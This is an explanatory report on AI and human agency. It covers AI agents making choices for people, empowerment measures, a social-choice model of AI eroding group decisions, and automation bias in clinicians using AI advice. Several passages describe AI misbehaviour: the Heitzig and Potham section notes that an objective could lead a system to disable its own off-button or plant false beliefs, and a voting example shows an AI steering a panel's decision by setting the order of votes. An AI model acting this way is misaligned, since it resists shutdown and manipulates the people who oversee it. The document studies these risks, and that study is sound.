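The larger study used the Facebook records of 1,000 Americans, who together followed about 110,000 pages. For each person, the researchers drew 50 pairs of these pages and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. They gave a generic agent no information about the person, and gave a personalised agent the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. The researchers compared both agents' picks with a random pick from each pair. Because each person had already chosen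 to follow both pages, the random picks show their tastes without an agent's selection. The researchers did not observe people choosing between the two pages unaided.

In the smaller study, 348 people chose for themselves. They picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 each, and agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number. The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the human baseline in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

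| | Generic agent, Facebook | Personalised agent, Facebook | Generic agent, catalogues | Personalised agent, catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Diversity of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

(Psychological diversity meant variety in the personalities of a page's followers in the Facebook study, and variety in the items' descriptions in the other.)

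The Facebook effects are small, and the two studies' results only partly match. In both, the generic agent favoured popular things, very strongly with the catalogues. Personalisation reduced this tendency and even reversed it in the second study, but the personalised agent's picks covered a narrower psychological range than the person's own.

The agent's method also mattered. When it chose items one at a time, guided by the person's own picks in that catalogue, the diversity of topics fell 1.72 standard deviations below a random selection, compared with 0.36 when people chose for themselves. This was probably because each item it chose was added to its instructions as further evidence of the person's taste, so an early run of thrillers would lead to more thrillers.

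Ranking alone had very little effect on people's choices. Matz and colleagues showed people the catalogues in random order, in order of general appeal or in an order that GPT-5.2 had tailored to them, and everyone could still browse all 150 items. The choices differed slightly in popularity between the random and tailored orders. This suggests that a ranking does limited harm when the whole list remains in view, and that handing over the choice does more harm. It is weak evidence about medicine, however, because someone picking a dozen films can easily look around, whereas a frightened patient who needs one treatment may not read past the first option.

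A person can also choose from a narrower range without having less agency. A man who watches only westerns because he loves them is choosing for his own reasons. In the catalogue study, random selections were more distinctive and more diverse than people's own choices, so if variety were the test of agency, choosing at random would show more agency than choosing for oneself. More troublingly, people with unusually varied tastes generally did not get unusually varied picks from their agents. The main exception was agents that were given the person's actual choices from the same catalogue, especially when those agents made all their picks at once.

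### Measuring options in bits

Another approach is to measure how much people could bring about, rather than what they pick. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes such a measure, called empowerment, and proposes it as something evolution might favour in living things. Sugar gives a bacterium more options by letting it survive longer and reach more places, and money gives a person more options too.

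Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that result, as far as the agent can perceive them. Writing A for the action and S for the resulting state:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows which action the agent will take. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is how much the action determines the result, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. "Maximum" refers to the mix of actions that makes this difference largest, because the measure concerns what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

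Suppose each of the man's four treatments reliably leads to a different outcome. The difference between his uncertainty before and after choosing is largest when all four choices are equally likely. Before he chooses, the uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the same as for two coin tosses. After he chooses, none remains, so his empowerment is 2 bits. If he can choose only from a shortlist of two that the system shows him, his empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the hospital will operate whatever he asks for, his empowerment is zero. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an abstract version of this last case, a state in which every action has the same outcome.

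Real treatments are much less reliable. In ProtecT, 85% of men could not have intercourse six years after surgery, against 52% after implants. Even if the treatments caused all of this difference, a shortlist of the two would give a man less than a tenth of a bit of control over this outcome. Empowerment therefore measures control over outcomes rather than agency.

The number also doesn't measure whether the options are worth having. If the hospital replaced monitoring with a treatment that reliably injures people, the man would still have 2 bits. If it added a fifth, useless treatment with a distinct result, he would have 2.32 bits.

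A score of 1 bit also doesn't show whether he can ask for the other treatments. Whether the score reflects this depends on how many actions ahead one counts, which Klyubin and colleagues call the time horizon. If only his next action counts, a shortlist of two gives 1 bit with or without a link to the other treatments. If two actions count, the link restores the full 2 bits, because he can click and then choose. But the measure concerns what he could do in principle, so a link in small grey type counts as much as a doctor who offers to go through the other two.

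### Training AI to leave people with options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to repair the measure by tying it to goals. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. They suggest squaring these figures to give more weight to goals the person can reliably achieve, then adding them up and taking the logarithm to base 2. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of four goals they choose still scores 2 bits. Someone with only an even chance of achieving each scores log₂ (4 × ¼), which is zero.

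This version also allows for human error, which changes how long a menu should be. If a person is five times as likely to pick the item he wants as any other particular item, its formula gives him 0.47 bits with two items on the menu, 0.64 with four, and 0.47 again with eight. The score falls at eight because he picks the wrong item too often. A machine that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible, whereas one that maximised this version would stop at about four. So a shortlist can sometimes give people more power to get what they want.

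Their system would also sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case it was a mistake. But they acknowledge that the same objective could lead the system to disable a button that would destroy it, or to give people false beliefs about one another. The work is theoretical and counts every possible goal equally, including goals the person doesn't have, so it doesn't fully answer the objection about whether options are worth having.

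In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler version of the idea to assistants that suggest code. They cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was. They then trained the assistant on the longest stretch of the continuation that stayed above a set probability. The assistant learned to fill in routine code and stop where the programmer would have a real decision to make.

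Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the new one. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and people accepted a larger share, 8.1% against 6.2%. In tests where another language model played the programmer, the success rate was on average nearly three times as high as with an assistant that had more conventional training. All the tasks were competition-style puzzles, so the results may not carry over to ordinary programming.

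Other fields pose a more basic difficulty, because a predictable step can still be important. If nine out of ten men with the same test results have surgery, "surgery" is the easiest word on the form to predict. An assistant designed to fill in predictable steps might enter it, although whether to have surgery is the decision the man most needs to make for himself.

Researchers also use empowerment to evaluate AI systems. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to gauge how capable the agents are. A high score means that an agent can have a lot of influence, but it doesn't show how much influence the people around the agent can have.

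An assistant that increases its user's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms. They built simulated worlds on a five-by-five grid, in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander tried to move around. They tested different combinations of assistant abilities and objectives across 400 random layouts. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination, the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

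The highest and lowest figures both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. An assistant trained to infer and pursue the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts. One trained to maximise the user's empowerment did so in 27%, apparently because it already allowed for the bystander's movements, so freezing the bystander was less useful. Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that weighted the two people equally. In about half of the layouts where the bystander had lost out, this objective left the bystander better off than the random assistant did, but the user achieved less.

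### Three ways to lose a group decision

In many hospitals, a group of doctors discusses a cancer case before anyone advises the patient. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models such groups with social choice theory, the mathematics of how people's preferences become a joint decision. The central idea is a decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

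Moon and Boudreaux assume in their model that having agency in a group means belonging to coalitions that can decide things, and that AI systems can count as members. They track three quantities as a group changes: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. These quantities don't measure whether the members understand the case or vote for reasons of their own.

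Take three doctors who decide by majority. Any two can settle the matter, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. AI can erode the doctors' agency by three routes:

- **Disenfranchisement.** The hospital lets software handle most of the work and takes two doctors off the panel. One person now decides everything that the software does not.
- **AI enfranchisement.** The hospital keeps the three doctors and gives two AI systems a vote each. A majority is now three out of five, which makes ten minimal coalitions. Only one of them consists entirely of humans.
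- **Agenda control.** The same three doctors vote by the same rule, but an AI system determines which treatments they vote on. A head count would show no change.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A panel with one all-powerful senior doctor meets this condition, but so does a panel of three doctors who must all agree. Whether this is alarming depends on who belongs to the coalition. The model defines the end state but does not show that any institution is approaching it.

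Boudreaux told RAND that the loss could be permanent because AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might have lost the expertise to use it, and removing the systems would be costly. He suggests watching for warning signs by tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system covers. He and Moon also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, though requiring a minimum number of people would not prevent AI systems from controlling which options those people see.

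### How the order of votes can pick the winner

Agenda control can work even if every doctor sees every option and votes honestly. Suppose the three doctors are choosing between surgery (A), radiotherapy (B) and monitoring (C). The first prefers them in the order A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever treatment wins, two doctors would have preferred the same alternative.

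If the panel votes on two treatments at a time, somebody has to choose the order. Whoever does so also chooses the winner:

| Order of votes | Winner if everyone votes honestly | Winner if everyone votes tactically |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| C against A, then the winner against B | B | A |

With honest voting, the treatment that enters last always wins. Tactical doctors look ahead to the second vote, which changes the winner in each row, but the winner still depends on the order. An AI system that sets the order can therefore produce any of the three results without voting or saying anything false about a treatment, as long as it can predict how the doctors will vote. The order also determines the winner when the system isn't aiming for a particular result, as when a program lists the treatments alphabetically.

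Such circles do not arise in every group. If two of the doctors put surgery first and everyone votes honestly, surgery wins whatever the order of the votes. Leaving an option out is more powerful because it doesn't depend on a circle. A system that drops surgery from the list defeats it even if all three doctors would have chosen it. The doctors could protect themselves against both kinds of influence by writing down and ranking their own options before they see the system's list. They would then notice if a treatment was missing, and if their preferences did form a circle, they would know that no treatment was the majority favourite.

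## How AI advice changes a clinician's judgement

The doctors would protect their judgement, as well as their list of options, by writing down their own ranking before seeing the AI's advice. AI advice has improved medical judgement in some large trials and distorted it badly in some small experiments. The effect depends a lot on what doctors do when the AI's answer differs from their own.

### From the machine's suggestion to the doctor's signature

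A pathologist had to examine the biopsy of the man with prostate cancer and grade the cancer before anyone could rank his treatments. The grade largely determines whether his doctor offers surveillance first. Suppose an AI system had already analysed the slides and wrongly labelled one area "intermediate risk". The pathologist, working alone, would have called the cancer low-risk.

After seeing the AI's label, the clinician starts by asking whether the grade is intermediate and adjusts from there, rather than asking what the grade is. Psychologists call this anchoring, and people who do it tend to adjust too little.

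She then looks at the labelled area and finds slightly irregular glands. On an unlabelled slide she might have dismissed them as harmless, but now they seem to support the label. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which doctors accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, possibly because a suggestion makes people favour evidence that confirms what they already believe.

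Next she has to decide whether to check the label. Regrading the slides from scratch might take twenty minutes, while accepting the label takes one click. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes an argument Skitka and colleagues drew from aviation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

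So she accepts the label and signs the report. The report has her name on it but no record of how she reached the grade, and the man's doctor reads it as a pathologist's independent finding.

The pathologist showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The EU's AI Act mentions this bias by name. By acting on a wrong output despite the evidence on her slides, she made an error of commission. A doctor can also make an error of omission, such as overlooking a tumour because the machine did not mark it.

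Her steps were reasonable, and would have taken her to the correct grade sooner if the label had been right. People are also vulnerable to bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. But a human colleague who is struggling with a case will often hesitate, or mention that the sample is poor.

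### Why the machine gives no warning

Most tools give warning signs when they are failing, but most AI systems do not. Buijsman and colleagues start with a shovel, whose damage a person can see before picking it up and feel afterwards. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how it goes wrong, and they pause the scan if a patient breathes at the wrong moment because they know the image will be inaccurate. Cockpits have warning lights, and pilots memorise what to do when each one comes on. The Boeing 737 Max failed in a way that its pilots had not been trained to recognise, and people rightly saw this as a serious design error.

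AI systems fail in patterns. They become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they sometimes depend on accidental features, as when an image recogniser mistakes other bright yellow objects for bananas. Users can't see which features a system is using, so they can't tell when it has picked up the wrong ones. Confidence scores only partly solve this problem, because tiny changes to an image can produce a badly wrong answer with a high confidence score.

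A doctor cannot tell from published accuracy figures whether a program is right about a particular patient. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, imagine a program that detects 95% of pneumonias on chest X-rays and correctly clears 90% of patients without the disease. If 100 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the program will flag 95 of them along with 90 patients without it, so just over half of its alarms will be right. A good probability estimate for the individual patient would reduce the doctor's doubt about an alarm, as Toma and Yusupov accept, but would not remove it. Unusual patients are a particular risk. For example, programs trained on people of mixed ages can fail on children's wrists, where the growing bone looks different.

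A failing system can go unnoticed for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard for them to judge how well a system performs across a whole population.

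Buijsman and colleagues think that a lack of warnings undermines metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Doubt normally makes a skilled person slow down and look again. If the system's outputs never prompt doubt, people will trust it in the wrong cases and distrust it in others.

### Switching and standing firm

Appropriate reliance therefore means following the AI when it is right and keeping to one's own judgement when it is wrong. A doctor can be good at one of these and very bad at the other.

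Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether each of 100 cancers is low-risk. The AI is right in 90 cases and the doctor in 80, and their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong in the cases the AI gets wrong than in the others. Both are right in 72 cases (90% of 80), only the AI is right in 18, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in 26 cases, and in each of those the doctor must either adopt the AI's answer or keep their own.

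Let *a* be the share of the 18 cases in which she rightly switches, and *b* the share of the 8 in which she rightly stands firm. The number of cases she finally gets right is:

accuracy = 72 + 18a + 8b

A second useful quantity is a + b − 1, which is how much more often she switches when the AI is right than when it is wrong. This is labelled "discrimination" in the table.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | a | b | Accuracy | Discrimination |
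|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores the AI | 0 | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85 | 0 |
| Always defers | 1 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Judges each case, imperfectly | 0.6 | 0.9 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Judges each case perfectly | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 |

Accuracy rises from 80 to 90 over the first three rows, although the doctor never tells a good recommendation from a bad one. As accuracy rises, her own contribution disappears. She gets 8 cases right that the AI would have got wrong when she ignores it, but none when she always defers, so the results would then be the same without her.

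The doctor in the fourth row also scores 90, so a hospital that recorded only accuracy could not tell her from one who always defers unless the AI got worse. Suppose a new scanner produces images unlike the training data and the AI's accuracy falls to 70%. The accuracy of the doctor who always defers also falls to 70%. If the other doctor keeps the same *a* and *b*, she gets 86 cases right.

A doctor does better than one who always defers to the AI only if she rightly keeps her own answer more often than she wrongly keeps it, that is, if 8b > 18(1 − a). If she switches in fewer than 10 of the 18 cases where switching is right, she cannot match constant deference, even if she stands firm in all 8 of the others. Telling such a doctor to use her own judgement could therefore harm patients, even if it preserves her agency.

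Assuming independent errors is also generous, because a blurred slide is hard for both the doctor and the machine, and the more their mistakes overlap, the less the doctor can add. If both were wrong in 6 of the 100 cases instead of 2, the doctor would be right where the machine was wrong in only 4, and perfect discrimination would give 94 correct answers.

### Where AI has helped doctors find cancer

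In MASAI, the largest trial of AI-supported reading, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious findings (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

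Screening with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, against 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), covers cancers diagnosed within two years of a clear screen or before the next one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the result ruled out AI-supported screening being more than 20% worse, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

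These results are strong, but they come from one AI system in one country, where the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Nobody yet knows the effect on deaths, or on how many women receive treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them. MASAI measured the accuracy of a whole screening programme, without separating *a* from *b*. Some of the gain may have come from radiologists using the highlights well, and some from the way the system allocated second readers.

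*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) discusses two other studies alongside MASAI. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI system paired with one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did, and the AI alone found about 98% as many. It would therefore be hard to notice if a radiologist in a programme like ScreenTrustCAD contributed nothing.

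Colonoscopy trials show a similar effect. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports that such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 people, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. In the smaller trial, most of the extra adenomas were under a centimetre across. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

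Sánchez suggests that AI helps in these tasks because the doctor can easily check the output by looking at the spot the software points to. Checking a whole diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits Liu and colleagues' point that people defer more when checking is harder.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

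Good AI systems make few errors in trials, so researchers studying automation bias usually plant some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

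| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, read mammograms far less accurately when the AI's advice was wrong. Dratsch called this surprising in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

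If these rates hold across the 40 test images, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of them right and the very experienced about 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced readers rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and followed most of the wrong ones.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the drop was due to the advice. The readers never rated the images without it, so nobody knows how they would have done on the 12 images unaided. Diagnostic Imaging says the researchers acknowledged this limitation. An error rate of 30% is also far higher than a screening programme would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

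*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* makes the missing comparison on a small scale. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some cases, the AI wrongly marked healthy arteries as possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers rated these cases unremarkable 63.3% of the time when working alone, but only 23.3% when shown the false alarm. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected very experienced readers completely in this study and only partly in the mammogram experiment, though both studies had very few of them.

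AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. Researchers tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in the British health service as they read 60 examinations. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Errors of omission may therefore begin with where readers look, before they consciously weigh the AI's advice.

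Similar errors occur in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of machine-read heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs. The evidence for AI's benefits still comes from much larger studies than the evidence for its harms. Sánchez attributes this partly to trials usually having enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect a harm.

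### Doctors and language models

A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram. In the best-known early trial, doctors gained little from access to a chatbot that outscored them, a problem almost the opposite of automation bias. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 and their normal references had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with the references alone. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

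GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is dated, but it showed that a doctor can have access to excellent advice and gain almost nothing from it. In the formula, *a* was low. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, summarise later trials as suggesting that training and a better division of work between doctor and model might help. Yet bad advice can still mislead trained doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output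 critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

In one trial, doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the errors probably lowered performance on those cases by about twice as much as the averages suggest. All participants had taken the same course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

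Cusacovich and colleagues tried a more lifelike setting. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, deliberately difficult ones. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations.)

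The researchers also dealt with a problem in measuring automation bias. A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a machine may have copied it or may have made the same mistake independently. So they also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, without showing doctors its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, unassisted doctors gave a matching wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see the suggestion. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to automation bias, and in a study of this size it could also be due to chance. The 38.8% is good evidence that doctors and machines make some of the same errors.

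The assistant appeared to raise accuracy most in the hardest cases, by about 44 percentage points, and to lower it slightly in the easiest, by about 8. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers classed a case as hard if unassisted doctors had done badly on it, and some of those doctors will just have been unlucky. The study also gave no evidence that doctors using the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

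*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, patients talked to a chatbot before the appointment, and it sent the specialist a report with a medical history and a preliminary diagnosis. When patients used the chatbot by themselves, consultations were 28.7% shorter than in the group without it, and patients found communication easier.

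If the specialists had copied the chatbot's reports, their notes should have differed from those of specialists who received none. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

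This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the specialists checked the reports. They spent about 15 seconds on each one. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in two-thirds of cases and rarely conflicted with it. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. Copying can't be detected when the specialist would have reached the same diagnosis unaided. To measure *b*, researchers would need enough cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

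The rate of automation bias varies across these trials. Wrong advice impairs judgement most in experiments that plant many errors, give participants little reason to doubt the source, and involve less experienced people. Specialists who see the patient in person can compare a report with their own evidence, which may explain much of the difference.

### Disagreeing with a more accurate system

Sometimes a doctor does notice a disagreement and knows that the AI is right more often than she is. In the worked example, they disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them (69%). If she knows nothing else about a case, her best choice is to switch to the AI's answer.

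She usually has other information about the case. Suppose she notices that the slide is badly stained, and such staining is three times as common in cases where the AI is wrong and she is right as in cases where the AI is right and she is wrong. The odds in favour of the AI then fall from 18:8 to 18:24, so she should keep her own judgement. Any clue more than 2.25 times as common when the AI is wrong would be enough. A vague feeling of certainty is unlikely to meet that standard unless she has tracked how often it has been right.

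Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss a harder example in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding comes to hospital short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary program called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced Dr Parker would give no drugs and watch the patient closely. Untreated clots can kill, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and the guidelines have no clear recommendation for a clot this small.

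Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who takes evidence seriously will defer to a superior system, although they worry about what this does to patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that the doctor and the program have different evidence. PE-TER has compared the patient with many similar people, while Dr Parker has seen that this patient is stable and has heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. She must also be able to give the patient reasons for what she does. Pozzi and colleagues add that researchers often overstate how accurate medical AI is, but that objection doesn't apply where a good trial has shown a system to be better. Their point about different evidence still holds in those cases, because what Dr Parker knows about this patient could change the odds.

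Laws and professional guidelines tend to require that a human be able to overrule the machine, but they seldom specify when a human should. A doctor who overruled it every time would be back at 80 correct cases out of 100. Pozzi and colleagues warn of the dangers of overruling a machine with an example from outside medicine. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park in England overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and the crash seriously injured five people.

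Kempt and Nagel propose that any disagreement between a doctor and a diagnostic AI should go to another doctor. The worked example gives this idea more support than Pozzi and colleagues do. Suppose a colleague who is also right 80% of the time, and whose errors are also independent, settles each of the 26 disagreements. Both *a* and *b* are then 0.8, and accuracy rises to 92.8%, which is better than always deferring to the AI. The gain would be smaller in practice, because doctors with similar training make similar mistakes, and it would disappear if the colleague just deferred to the AI. A patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait for another opinion, as Pozzi and colleagues object, but a man with slow-growing prostate cancer usually can.

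Pozzi and colleagues question whether every disagreement between a doctor and a machine must be settled in favour of one of them. Dr Parker might take PE-TER's output as a prompt to look again, and settle on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. The doctor and the machine can both be partly right or both be wrong, so agreement isn't proof either, and it is even weaker evidence if the doctor saw the machine's answer before forming her own. Pozzi and colleagues' approach suits decisions that allow a middle course and a later change of mind. It is less useful for surgery such as prostate removal, which offers no middle course.

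A clinician's response should therefore depend on why she and the system disagree. If both have the same image and she finds nothing unusual about the case, she should lean towards whichever of them is more accurate, even when that is the system. If she has information that the system lacks, she should weigh it and write down why it changed her mind. Sánchez cites similar advice from the ethicist Sokol, who says doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without appealing to the fact that the system produced it.

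Dr Parker may instead disagree with PE-TER about how much each risk matters. Her estimates of the risk of a bleed and the risk from the clot could match PE-TER's, and she could still prefer to wait because this patient dreads another bleed more than most people do. PE-TER's greater accuracy would then give her no reason to defer to it, and the patient would be the person to ask about how to weigh the risks.

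## Whose values a medical recommendation expresses

Disagreements about how much each risk matters, like Dr Parker's with PE-TER, can arise with any system that ranks treatments. The system must maximise something, often survival, and whoever chose that goal made a value judgement for every patient.

### One set of probabilities, two rankings

Two hypothetical men, Martin and Joseph, have the same prostate cancer and the same chances of each outcome. The numbers are invented but roughly follow the pattern in the ProtecT trial.

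| Treatment | Cancer spreads | Needs pads | Loses erections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Surgery | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| External radiotherapy | 6% | 5% | 70% |
| Implants | 8% | 5% | 60% |

Each man divides 100 points among the three outcomes according to how much he wants to avoid them. Martin, whose brother died of prostate cancer, gives 90 points to the cancer spreading and 5 to each of the others. Joseph gives 60 points to the cancer spreading and 20 to each of the others. A treatment's score is the average of the three outcomes' chances, weighted by the man's points, and a lower score is better. For Martin, surgery scores (4 × 90 + 20 × 5 + 80 × 5) ÷ 100, or 8.6.

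| Treatment | Martin | Joseph | A system that counts only spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 11.5 | 16.0 | 10 |
| Surgery | 8.6 | 22.4 | 4 |
| External radiotherapy | 9.15 | 18.6 | 6 |
| Implants | 10.45 | 17.8 | 8 |

Joseph's ranking is the reverse of Martin's, even though Joseph considers the spread of cancer three times as bad as incontinence. The system in the last column gives 100 points to spread and none to anything else, which is a value judgment even if it looks neutral. It ranks the treatments correctly for Martin and in reverse order for Joseph. Its probabilities are all correct, so better data would not fix the ranking for Joseph.

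For a man who splits his remaining points equally between the two side effects, surgery ranks first if he gives spread more than about 86 points, external radiotherapy if he gives it between about 76 and 86, and monitoring if he gives it fewer. Few people know their priorities that precisely. Adding up points can also misrepresent a man's preferences, since he might cope with either side effect but not with both. The scores are therefore more useful for starting a discussion about treatment than for settling the choice.

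### McDougall's argument

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall criticised a real system of this kind, IBM's Watson for Oncology. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, describe how it worked. Watson took details such as the patient's age, tumour stage and other illnesses from the medical record, and the doctor checked them. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained it, and it could search more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), ranking them by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

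McDougall starts from the idea behind shared decision-making, that two patients in the same clinical situation may need different treatments because they want different things. Watson ranked treatments by one value, longer life, which the patient had not chosen. Nothing in the system encouraged doctor or patient to notice this, so they might think the computer had worked out the right answer. The patient could still bring up other priorities, but only in response to a finished list. McDougall feared that medicine, after decades of moving away from "doctor knows best", would now adopt "computer knows best".

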